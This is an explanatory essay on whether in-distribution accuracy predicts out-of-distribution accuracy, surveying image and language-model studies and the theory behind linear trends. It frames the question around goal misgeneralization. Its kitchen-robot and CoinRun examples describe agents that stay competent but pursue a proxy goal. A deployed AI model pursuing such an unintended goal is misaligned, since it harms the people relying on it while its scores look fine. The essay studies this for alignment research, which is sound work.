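# What in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy correlations imply for selecting models whose goals generalize

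## What do these correlations measure, and what does it mean for a goal to generalize?

Model selection is the step in machine learning where a developer who has trained several models picks one to use. The candidates may differ in architecture, in hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate) or only in the random numbers used to start training. They may also be checkpoints, which are snapshots of one model at different points in a training run. Developers usually pick the candidate with the highest accuracy on examples that resemble the training data. For many tasks, researchers have found that this accuracy also predicts how the candidates will rank on data of a different kind. People who work on AI alignment worry that a model could do well in training and afterwards keep its skills but pursue something its designers never wanted, a failure that accuracy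 may not reveal. The practical question is whether selecting for accuracy also helps to avoid that failure.

### Twenty models and one score

Suppose a developer has to deploy one of twenty trained models whose scores lie within half a percentage point of one another. Twenty is a realistic number, since Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, trained twenty models with random hyperparameters for each method and test setting, then compared rules for choosing among them.

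Each model comes from standard training, called empirical risk minimization. An algorithm adjusts the model f to minimize its average error on the n training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ measures how far the model's answer is from the right one. Before training, the developer holds back some of the data. A model's performance on that data is its validation score, and developers usually select the model with the highest score. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held back 20% of the data; *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), which also selects its models this way, held back 10%.

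The held-back examples are in-distribution (ID) data: they come from the same source as the training data and contain the same things in the same proportions. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a source that differs in some way. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of a kitchen robot that has to work in different homes and satellite-image software that should still perform well next year. The paper points out that a good validation score guarantees performance only on new samples from the original distribution. Anyone who uses that score to choose a model for other conditions is assuming, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state, that the training data and the eventual test data follow similar distributions.

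"OOD" is a loose label for data that differ from the training data in any respect, such as photographs with fog added or photographs from another continent.

Most photographs of cows show them on grass, so a model trained to detect cows can rely on the animal's shape or on the grass. Shape is a core feature, meaning that its relation to the right answer holds both in training and after the shift. Grass is a spurious feature, which predicts the right answer in training but stops doing so after the shift. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), the source of this example, the software recognized cows on Alpine pastures but missed or poorly classified cows on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the example to illustrate shortcuts, which are decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions.

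Within the training distribution, grass is evidence of cows, so relying on it is not an error, and a model that ignored it might score slightly worse. Whether grass counts as a "spurious" cue depends on where the model is used next. In photographs from a different set of meadows, grass would still help the model identify cows.

So the developer's twenty models may include some that rely on shape and some that rely on grass, all with about the same validation score. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this underspecification. Many models fit the training data and score about equally well on validation, but they behave differently on data from outside the training distribution. Selecting by validation score alone then makes an arbitrary choice among these models, even when one of them relies on the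 right features.

### Each model is a point

Researchers need many models to find out whether ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy, since each model yields only one pair of numbers. Miller and colleagues train a large and varied set of models on one distribution, then measure each model's accuracy on two test sets, one from that distribution and one from another. They draw a scatter plot with one point per model, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis. The correlation is calculated across all the points, so it describes a population of models and depends on which models the researchers include.

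If the points lie close to a rising line, the models show what the paper's title calls "accuracy on the line." The line is usually straight only after a change of scale. Miller and colleagues use the probit transform, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1, and about 98% becomes 2. If a shift lowered every model's accuracy by half a unit on this scale, a model with 98% ID accuracy would fall to about 94% and one with 84% would fall to about 69%, but their order would stay the same. For model selection, a large drop doesn't matter as long as the best model before the shift is still the best after it.

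The cloud can take other shapes. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) describes five and suggests a cause for each. It associates a rising line with a mild shift. A vertical line means that models with the same ID accuracy have very different OOD accuracies, which is a sign of underspecification, and a cloud with no trend has a similar explanation. A flat line near the bottom means that every model does poorly on the new data because the shift is too severe for anything to carry over. In a falling line, or inverse correlation, models with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy. Choosing the model with the top validation score works well in the first case, gains nothing in the next three, and consistently leads to a bad choice in the fifth.

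Even a rising line may be of little use to the developer with the twenty models. A trend across models with 60% to 95% accuracy helps predict the effect of large differences, but these twenty models have similar ID accuracies. On the invented line above, ID accuracies between 94.5% and 95% correspond to OOD accuracies between roughly 86.4% and 87.4%. If individual models' OOD accuracies differ from the line by more than a percentage point, their validation scores hardly help to rank them.

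### Goals, proxies and a kitchen robot

Now suppose the twenty models are controllers for a kitchen robot. The designers' intended goal, the one they want the robot to pursue in every situation, is to put dirty dishes in the dishwasher. In all the training kitchens, the sink happened to hold all the dirty dishes and nothing else. A controller that loads whatever is in the sink therefore earns the same reward as one that looks for dirty dishes. "Empty the sink into the dishwasher" is a proxy goal, which is a different goal that leads to the same or nearly the same behaviour in training.

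The robot can fail in a new home in two ways. It may drop the plates because they are of an unfamiliar, slippery kind, which is a capability failure. Or the dirty plates may be on the table while a clean salad bowl and a watch are in the sink, and the robot loads the bowl and the watch but leaves the plates. This is goal misgeneralization, because the robot is as competent as before but pursues the proxy of loading whatever is in the sink. In CoinRun, the video game used in the best-known experiment, the intended goal was to reach a coin and the proxy was to reach the end of the level.

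Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), who ran that experiment, argue in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the second failure may be more dangerous, because a capable agent with a wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, while a clumsy agent causes little beyond accidents.

The formal definition from Langosco and colleagues has two conditions. The agent must earn low reward in the new environment, and its behaviour must be more probable if it is optimizing some reward than if it is a device, following a fixed rule with no aim. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the model must still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. By "capable" they mean, provisionally, that a little extra tuning would make it do the task well. The definitions can therefore disagree on borderline cases.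 If the robot's camera cannot see the table, Shah and colleagues would count the abandoned plates as a capability failure, while the first two conditions could still hold.

A kitchen with dirty plates on the table is a distinguishing input, a situation in which the intended goal and the proxy goal require different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal definition. A situation is non-distinguishing if every policy (rule for choosing actions) that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. Training in such a situation can never discourage a model from pursuing the proxy perfectly, because a model that does so loses no reward. A situation is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the optimum for the intended goal by a margin set by a constant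 C.

### From the better score to the right goal

Someone who hopes to choose goals by validation score could argue that the model with the highest ID accuracy is the most likely to have the intended goal. The argument has two premises: across models, higher ID accuracy goes with higher OOD accuracy, and a model with the intended goal will do better OOD than one with a proxy goal.

The problem is in the second premise, because OOD inputs need not be distinguishing inputs. Suppose controller A looks for dirty dishes and succeeds in 95% of kitchens like those in training, while controller B empties the sink and succeeds in 96%. In new homes with dimmer light and heavier plates, but with the dirty dishes still in the sink, A succeeds in 90% of kitchens and B in 91%. The controller with higher in-distribution accuracy also has higher OOD accuracy, but it is B, which has the wrong goal.

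If the new homes are changed so that half of them have the dirty dishes on the table, A stays at 90%, but B fails completely in that half and drops to about 45%. With ten controllers of each type and varying dexterity, the plot would have two rising bands, one half as high as the other. Within each band, more dexterous robots score higher on both axes, but we can't tell from a robot's ID score which band it belongs to. If all twenty had learned the proxy, the plot would be a single clean rising line. The correlation would look excellent, but we could see the problem from the line's low height.

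Averaging makes this worse. If one training kitchen in a thousand had distinguished the proxy from the intended goal, pursuing the proxy would have lowered a robot's score by at most a tenth of a percentage point, which an ordinary difference in dexterity easily hides. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes a case of the same form, in which two driving models are scored on how closely they imitate human drivers. Model A predicts human driving better on wide, easy roads and worse in hazards. Because hazards are rare, A gets the better average score, even though it is catastrophically worse at driving safely.

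A more capable model doesn't necessarily have a better goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a hypothetical system that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the outcomes of its actions and one that rates those outcomes. Improving the predictions would probably reduce capability failures. If the ratings are biased, though, the same improvement could make goal misgeneralization worse, because the system would plan more competently towards the wrong goal. Both parts affect accuracy, so we can't tell from a single accuracy figure which part is responsible for it.

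Accuracy is a count of right answers on a given set of inputs, while a goal is an explanation of behaviour that has to hold across situations, including ones where nobody has defined a right answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds a measure on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that ascribing a goal to a system is justified to the extent that it helps predict what the system does. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and cheese is placed on one side at random. The measure is how much better the hypothesis "it is after the cheese" predicts the mouse's moves than a coin flip would. A mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. If the cheese is always on the left, "it is after the cheese" and "it goes left" predict the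 same moves, so the two hypotheses get the same score however long the mouse is observed.

An observer has to vary the situation to separate such hypotheses. Brown and Young (2026) do this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, where they train agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and record which one it reaches first, running a hundred trials for every pair. For example, an agent trained to reach a red cross may face a blue cross and a red ring. Neither choice is correct, so accuracy is undefined for such a trial, but the choices are evidence about what the agent learned to pursue.

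*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be an objective property, and that a measure of it indicates only how well some formal model fits the system. The definition of Shah and colleagues already leaves room for much of this, since it doesn't require a model to represent a goal internally or desire it, and it allows several goals to be consistent with the same behaviour. The objection matters less than it might seem for the developer choosing among twenty controllers, who needs to know what each will do when the plates are on the table. But it does rule out treating "the model's goal" as a hidden label that a good enough score would reveal. Even when a controller's behaviour in new kitchens fits two goals equally well, or fits none, the developer can still check whether it leaves the watch alone.

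## How closely does accuracy on the training distribution predict accuracy elsewhere?

For some kinds of distribution shift, ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy so closely that a developer who selects models by validation score loses almost no OOD accuracy. Most of the evidence comes from image classification, where researchers first noticed the pattern.

### New test sets for old models

By 2018, researchers had been tuning image classifiers for about a decade on the same few popular test sets, including CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand. This tuning might have fitted the models to those particular test images, in which case high scores would be a poor guide to accuracy on new ones. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) checked this in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* by collecting a new CIFAR-10 test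 set, on which models lost 4 to 10 percentage points. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for both collections. For ImageNet, they went back to Flickr for photos uploaded in about the same period as the originals and paid online workers to label them under the original instructions.

When Recht and colleagues tested existing models on new CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, every model did worse, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. On CIFAR-10 the results lay close to a straight line, new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%, so each extra point on the old test went with about 1.7 more points on the new one. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drop to the new images being slightly harder, since later models should have gained less on the new images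 than on the old if they had only fitted the old test images better.

The ImageNet ranking changed slightly at the top. The model in first place on the old test (82.9%) came third on the new one, and the model in fourth place (82.5%) came first. But both scored 72.2% on the new images, so picking the old leader would have lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

### More than 3,000 models

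Collecting new test data with a dataset's original procedure produces only a mild shift. Miller and colleagues studied stronger ones. Their experiments covered more than 3,000 models and 100,000 test-set evaluations, with models ranging from old methods such as nearest neighbours (which copies the label of the most similar training example) to large neural networks. The models in each scatter plot differed in architecture, amount of training data, random seed and training algorithm.

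They plotted the accuracies on the probit scale because a straight line in plain percentages can't hold everywhere. The CIFAR-10 formula above works for the models it was fitted to, which scored between 83% and 98%, but it predicts an accuracy of about −5% for a model that scored 40%. Accuracy has to stay between 0% and 100%, while probit values have no upper or lower limit. The line on that scale is

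Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b,

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform, and a and b are the slope and offset for the shift in question. Any number this formula produces converts back into a possible accuracy. The similar logit scale also gives a much better fit than raw percentages.

The table gives the fit for some of the shifts. R² is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy, on the probit scale, that the line accounts for. If R² were 1, every model would lie exactly on the line.

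| Training data | OOD test data | What changes | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | rebuilt test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | same classes, images from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C Fog | artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | rebuilt test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| YCB-Objects | altered YCB-Objects | lighting and texture of rendered objects | 0.975 | 39 |
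| FMoW-WILDS | later FMoW-WILDS | satellite images from later years | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, pretrained models | new iWildCam-WILDS cameras | wildlife cameras in new places | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, models trained from scratch | new iWildCam-WILDS cameras | wildlife cameras in new places | 0.536 | 63 |

The satellite result is the most impressive of these for practical purposes. ID accuracy almost perfectly predicted each model's OOD accuracy in its worst world region, even though the training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the OOD images from 2016 to 2018. The wildlife result for models trained from scratch is much weaker, since the line leaves nearly half of the variation unexplained. There was no usable line on Camelyon17, a set of tumour images from several hospitals.

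Where a line did appear, the usual ways of improving a model moved it along the line. Miller and colleagues varied model size, regularization (penalties that discourage overfitting) and the settings of the training algorithm. They also tested networks after every pass through the training data, and trained others on random subsets as small as 1% of CIFAR-10. In each case R² stayed at 0.99. A small network trained for a long time and a large one stopped early would therefore have about the same OOD accuracy if their ID accuracies matched. Once a developer knows the validation score, knowing how the model was made would help little in predicting its OOD accuracy.

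Miller and colleagues conjecture that for several of these shifts, every model from standard training has an OOD accuracy within one percentage point of what the line predicts. If that is right, the model with the best ID accuracy can be at most two points less accurate OOD than the best available model, since it may lie a point below the line and a rival a point above it. This is about the strongest case for selecting by validation score. The score may still put the twenty near-equal models in the wrong order, but choosing the wrong one would lower OOD accuracy only slightly. The bound applies to true accuracies, and measuring them adds some error. With 10,000 test images, the 95% confidence interval extends up to about one point either way.

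### Pretraining and effective robustness

The conjecture covers only models trained on the ID data alone. Most developers now start from a pretrained model, which has already learned from a large general dataset, and fine-tune it by training it further on their own task. Miller and colleagues found that this sometimes changes the line. On CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, networks pretrained on ImageNet were more accurate both in and out of distribution but stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch. On the wildlife photographs, they formed a different line. Miller and colleagues guess that pretraining helps with new wildlife cameras because ImageNet shows animals from more angles than the training cameras do, whereas satellite images are all taken from overhead, so seeing more angles doesn't help.

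ImageNet models with no CIFAR-10 training could still classify CIFAR-10 images, because CIFAR-10's classes also occur in ImageNet. Their accuracy dropped between the original and rebuilt tests, but by less than usual, which suggests that part of the usual drop comes from training on the in-distribution data.

If a developer's candidates lie on two different lines, the one with the higher ID accuracy may be the worse choice. A measure called effective robustness describes how far a model is from the usual line. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define it as

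ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy after the shift, and β(acc₁) is the shifted accuracy that the line for ordinary models predicts. They use the example of one model that goes from 80% to 75% and another that goes from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly better after the shift, but it has lost far more. Suppose the line predicts 70% for the first model and 82% for the second. Then the first has an effective robustness of +5 points and the second −6.

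Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, many of them designed to be robust. Standard accuracy predicted accuracy on four sets of new photographs or video frames, with r² (a measure of fit) between 0.83 and 1.00. Few models did better on the new images than their standard accuracy predicted. Among the most accurate models, the main exceptions were trained on much more data. Three of these beat the prediction by 2.1, 1.5 and 1.1 percentage points, a margin called effective robustness. More data didn't guarantee a gain, as another model trained on 300 million images did slightly worse than predicted.

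Effective robustness is a poor basis for selection on its own, because a model can be far above the line and still be worse than its neighbours. For example, adversarially trained models, whose training includes images altered to fool them, averaged 6.7 points above the line on a test that scores a model on its worst video frame among near-identical ones. But those built on ResNet-50, a common network, were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the ordinary version. They had lost so much standard accuracy that the line predicted very low accuracy for them. A developer who cares about results after the shift should compare acc₂ directly where it is available.

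### A wider range of shifts

Many of the clearest linear trends come from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so they may reflect those datasets more than shifts in general. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) tested a much broader set of shifts in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They fine-tuned over 31,000 networks from nine ImageNet-pretrained architectures and evaluated them on 172 ID-OOD pairs drawn from 36 datasets. The shifts included moves from photographs to sketches and clip art, between wildlife cameras, and between hospitals.

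Only some of the pairs showed a clear rising line. The others showed a vertical line, a flat line near the bottom, or a cloud with no trend. In the pairs with vertical lines, ID accuracies were often close to 100%, and the networks' ranking on OOD data looked largely random from one pair to the next, so a developer had no generally robust architecture to pick instead.

Wenzel and colleagues nevertheless advise practitioners to focus on reducing ID error first. In their 172 pairs, higher ID accuracy never went systematically with lower OOD accuracy, so at worst, choosing models by ID accuracy didn't help. ID accuracy also predicted OOD error better than any other measure they computed from ID data, including calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) and resistance to adversarial changes. Only accuracy on another OOD dataset predicted it better. When errors were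 averaged over all the datasets, the architectures ranked in almost the same order by ID error as by OOD error. DeiT had the lowest errors (10.1% ID and 36.4% OOD), and DenseNet had the highest (14.5% and 44.3%). Two architectures with the same ID error, 12.4%, differed by about two percentage points in OOD error.

The advice to select models by in-distribution accuracy depends on out-of-distribution accuracy rarely falling as in-distribution accuracy rises. In the same year, Teney and colleagues reported some cases where it does fall. Wenzel and colleagues allow that such trade-offs may exist, but expect few in test sets that weren't designed to fool the models. A test for goal misgeneralization comes close to being designed that way, since it deliberately separates a proxy from the intended goal.

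### Specialized training methods

A developer who distrusts the validation score might hope to avoid the problem with a training method designed for unfamiliar data. Researchers in domain generalization have proposed many such methods. These researchers train a model on several sources, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and test it on a source it has never seen, such as sketches. A typical method pushes the network to rely on features that work the same way in every source.

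Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a testbed called DomainBed to compare standard training with eight methods designed to generalize to unseen data sources. They trained 45,900 networks on seven datasets, giving each method the same network architecture, number of hyperparameter trials and rule for choosing among the results. When they selected models on held-out data from the training sources, standard training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the unseen source, while the specialized methods ranged from 65.5% to 67.2%. No method beat standard training by more than one point on average under any of the three selection rules they tried.

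In the DomainBed paper, standard training also beat the best results it had found in earlier papers, for instance by two points on Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects in four styles. The paper attributes this to a larger network, varied distortions of the training images and careful tuning, and notes that these ordinary ways to raise ID accuracy also worked well OOD. DomainBed compares training methods and doesn't plot individual models, so it isn't direct evidence of a linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy. It does suggest that in 2020 a developer had little to gain by replacing standard training with a specialized method.

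That finding is now somewhat out of date. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared ten methods, and standard training came fifth or sixth depending on the setup. A method called SWAD, which looks for solutions where small changes to the network hardly affect its error, came first every time and beat standard training by 2.0 to 3.3 points. They also question how unfamiliar the test data were. On Office-Home, retraining only the last layer of an ImageNet model gave 67.9% accuracy, while retraining the whole network gave 65.5%. This suggests that much of the success on "unseen" sources came from what the network had already learned from ImageNet. The doubt is stronger for models pretrained on much of the public internet, because it is often hard to say what counts as OOD for them.

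### Newer vision and language models

Recent work on image models mostly agrees with the older results. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), which alters images gradually, ID and OOD accuracy are again correlated. Larger models did better after the shift, but this advantage came from their higher ID accuracy and disappeared once the analysis held ID accuracy fixed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compares 326 image classifiers and finds that vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, account for most of the fifteen highest OOD accuracies. It also warns that correlations between measures of model quality can change when the analysis covers only one family of models.

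There is less direct evidence on large models that answer questions about pictures. *OODBench* (2026) reports that the 2024 model GPT-4o scored 86.7% on ID images but 74.9% and 58.9% on two OOD sets. Gemini scored about two points higher than GPT-4o on the first OOD set and about two points lower on the second. These are individual scores, not a correlation, but no single number could have ranked the two models correctly on both sets.

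The closest language-model counterpart to the work of Miller and colleagues uses loss instead of accuracy. Loss is lower when a model gives more probability to the correct text. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied over 6,000 checkpoints and found that loss on general text predicts loss on the right answers to test questions, along a smooth curve. The curve held even on a test where one model's accuracy never rose above chance. Changing the pretraining data shifted the curve, while model size, training settings and even a fundamentally different architecture had little effect on it.

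They trained a 417-million-parameter version of the Llama model on two collections of web text, C4 and FineWeb-Edu. Both versions had an average validation loss of 3.58, but the average test loss was 4.78 for the C4 model and 4.04 for the FineWeb-Edu model. A third version, trained on a collection called the Pile, had the best validation loss, 3.41, and a test loss of 4.68. Choosing by validation loss would have picked the Pile model over the clearly better FineWeb-Edu model. Validation loss can therefore mislead badly when models have different training data, but among models that share training data it is a good guide and hard to improve on. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) tests several measures of the shape of a network's internal representations and finds that in-distribution loss predicts out-of-distribution loss better than any of them.

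Other studies reword benchmark questions to test whether models keep the same ranking. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), paraphrasing lowered the scores of 34 language models but left their order largely intact. *Position* (2025) finds exceptions among small models. On one task, a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model outscored the 4-billion-parameter version on the original questions but scored lower once the test included many variations of each question. The second result is what their sizes would suggest, so the original ranking may have been wrong.

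A language model's accuracy on one unfamiliar dataset may not predict its accuracy on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two families of models, OPT and OLMo2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used at most 128 examples from one dataset, chose the checkpoint with the best in-distribution accuracy, and tested it on seven other datasets. The largest OPT model scored 96.1% in-distribution, 86.0% on one of the other datasets and 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%. The largest OLMo2 model had a higher in-distribution accuracy, 98.0%. It scored 20 points higher than the OPT model on the dataset where OPT was near chance, but 16 points lower on a set of science questions.

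Boglioni and colleagues then removed the part of each OOD score that ID accuracy could explain, for each checkpoint, and tested whether the remainders were correlated across datasets. They found no consistent pattern. The remainders on two datasets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another. The remainder is similar to effective robustness, so a model that is above the line on one shift may well be below it on another. The study covers a single task with very little fine-tuning data, but its results are evidence against treating "generalizes well" as a single trait that developers could select for directly.

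### What a developer can infer

Miller and colleagues say that if the line holds for the shifts that matter, choosing the best model for those shifts comes down to choosing the best one on the ID test set. They add that a line under one shift makes it reasonable to expect a line under similar ones. Someone who has found a line relating accuracy on satellite images from 2013 to accuracy on images from 2018 therefore has grounds to choose a model for next year's images by validation score, as long as the candidates had the same training data and their scores differ by more than measurement error. The same line gives much less reason for confidence if the model will have to handle images from a new type of sensor.

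The developer can predict the order of the models by average accuracy this way, but an average can be far more predictable than its parts. *YourBench* (2025) rebuilt seven subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models, from Wikipedia articles and tested eight models on both versions. Averaged over the subjects, the two versions ranked the models identically. For individual subjects, the correlation between old and new scores was only 0.38. Similarly, the kitchen robot that loads the most dishes in familiar homes will probably load the most on average in similar new ones. Someone has to score the few homes with a watch in the sink separately to learn what the robot does there.

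## Why do the two accuracies line up?

The definition of accuracy doesn't require a linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. A model could do better on the training distribution by learning something useless elsewhere, and the older theory of distribution shift allowed for that. More recent explanations do predict a linear relationship, but they assume that models make similar mistakes or that the shift has no special connection to what the models learned.

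### Bounds on the gap

The older results limit how far a model's accuracy can move. Miller and colleagues give their general form as

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′),

where D is the training distribution, D′ is the shifted one, and d is a distance between them. A common choice of distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a well-known bound of this kind, which *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023) restates as

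OOD error ≤ ID error + ½ · divergence + joint error.

The divergence measures the size of the shift, and the joint error is the lowest combined error that any single model could have on the two distributions. Neither depends on which candidate the developer picks.

These bounds allow almost any ranking. Some models lost 15 percentage points on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, so a valid d for that shift must be at least 0.15. A model with 90% ID accuracy could then have anywhere from 75% to 100% OOD accuracy, and a model with 85% could have anywhere from 70% to 100%. Miller and colleagues point out that such a bound can predict OOD accuracy precisely only if it forces OOD accuracy to nearly equal ID accuracy. In the measurements, OOD accuracy is highly predictable from ID accuracy but clearly different from it.

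### Easy and hard pictures

Recht and colleagues suggested that the line could arise if the new test set differs from the old one only in having a larger share of hard pictures. For example, three hypothetical models might score 95%, 96% and 97% on easy pictures and 55%, 63% and 71% on hard ones. If 20% of the pictures in the old set are hard, the models' overall accuracies there are 87.0%, 89.4% and 91.8%. If 40% are hard in the new set, their accuracies there are 79.0%, 82.8% and 86.6%. Plotted against each other, these accuracies lie on a line. Each extra percentage point on the old test goes with about 1.6 on the new one, close to the 1.7 measured on CIFAR-10.

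Recht and colleagues offer this only as an illustration. It builds in much of what it is meant to explain, namely that accuracy on the hard pictures rises with accuracy on the easy ones.

### The Gaussian model

Miller and colleagues derive a line from assumptions about the data. In their model an input x is a list of d numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The inputs in each class form a round cloud:

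x given y ~ N(μ·y, σ²I).

The two clouds are centred at μ and −μ, each with spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier has a list of weights θ and outputs the sign of θᵀx, the weighted sum of the numbers in the input x.

The classifier is right when y·θᵀx is positive. This quantity has a normal distribution with mean θᵀμ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. Its accuracy is therefore

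acc_D(θ) = Φ(θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖)),

and the probit transform removes the Φ. On the probit scale, a model's ID score is the distance from a class centre to the decision boundary, measured in units of noise.

The shift moves the centres and changes the noise:

μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ.

Here α stretches or shrinks the original separation between the classes, γ scales the noise, and β sets the size of a push in a new direction Δ, a vector of length 1. Putting μ′ and σ′ into the accuracy formula gives

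Φ⁻¹(acc_D′) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_D) + (β/(γσ)) · (θᵀΔ/‖θ‖).

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every model. The second term depends on the cosine of the angle between the model's weights and the push, so two models with equal ID accuracy can have different OOD accuracy.

The theorem assumes that Δ is a uniformly random direction, independent of θ. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given one, so the cosine is close to zero. With probability at least 1 − δ, a model's distance from the line is at most

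(β/(γσ)) · √(2 ln(2/δ)/d),

which shrinks as 1/√d.

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, the slope is 0.7. Models with ID accuracies of 80%, 90% and 95% have probit scores of 0.84, 1.28 and 1.64. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 0.59, 0.90 and 1.15, which convert back to OOD accuracies of about 72%, 82% and 88%.

Now let d = 100,000, β = 0.5 and σ = 1. With 95% confidence, a random push moves a model's probit score by at most about 0.004, or roughly a tenth of a percentage point for the 90% model. For 3,000 models at once, the limit is about 0.008. In 100 dimensions, the limit for one model would be 0.14, and the 90% model could end up between about 78% and 85%.

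All of this depends on Δ being independent of the model. If the push points directly against the model's weights, the cosine is −1 however many dimensions there are, and the probit score falls by 0.5. The 90% model then drops to about 65% instead of 82%. Miller and colleagues simulated a push aimed at one classifier in a setting with much less noise (σ of about 0.03). By the formula, a push only 3% as long as the usual one lowers the target's probit score by almost 0.5 there. In the simulation, a push of that size made the accuracies depart from the line, the target's most of all.

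Dependence can also help a model. Extra training data from a distribution related to D′ contain information about Δ. When Miller and colleagues added 50 or 100 such examples to the training data in a simulation, OOD accuracy rose, ID accuracy fell, and the models formed separate lines. This may partly explain why pretrained models had their own line on the wildlife photographs.

The theorem covers only linear classifiers, although nearest-neighbour and random-forest models followed the same line in the simulation.

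### A test with image noise

The theorem assumes data clouds that are equally wide in every direction, but real data vary more in some directions than in others. Miller and colleagues show that the linear relationship between the two accuracies can then fail, even if the shift adds the same amount of noise to every coordinate. In one simulation, 490 of the 500 input coordinates were ordinary ones with a noise variance of 1/2, and ten low-noise coordinates had a variance of 1/200. The shift added 1/8 to each variance. This raises the standard deviation of an ordinary coordinate by 12% but makes that of a low-noise one about five times as large. By the accuracy formula, a model that reached 95% using only low-noise coordinates would fall to about 63%, while a model that reached 90% using only ordinary ones would fall to about 87%. The shift was not designed to hurt a particular model, but it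 does the most damage to the low-noise coordinates, which are also the most useful ones in training.

If the added noise has the same covariance as the data (the same pattern of variances and correlations), its variance in each direction is proportional to the data's, and the theory predicts a linear relationship between the two accuracies. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 models. The linear fit had an R² of 0.44 with independent noise of equal variance at every pixel, and 0.93 with noise of similar strength that matched the covariance of CIFAR-10 images.

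This is good evidence that the Gaussian model captures something about real networks, since it predicted which of two similar corruptions would give the better line. But it tests only one kind of corruption on one dataset. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain precisely why artificial fog gives such a clean line when ordinary noise doesn't.

### Models that fail on the same inputs

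In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) assume nothing about the shape of the data. They look at which inputs each model gets right and show that two conditions together are enough for the models' accuracies to fall approximately on a line.

One condition is that a weaker model is seldom right where a stronger one is wrong. Mania and Sra call the probability of this event the dominance probability. If two models with 70% and 80% accuracy made their mistakes independently, this probability would be 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Among 66 ImageNet models, it was below 0.09 for every pair and below 0.05 for 76% of pairs.

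The other condition is that certain groups of inputs are about as likely after the shift as before. For any three models, these groups are formed by sorting inputs by which of the three get them right, and the condition applies only to groups on which the models differ. Between the original and rebuilt ImageNet tests, the probabilities of these groups changed by a factor of between 0.69 and 1.38, with an uncertainty of less than 0.01.

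Mania and Sra construct examples to show that neither condition is enough alone. In both, three models have ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%:

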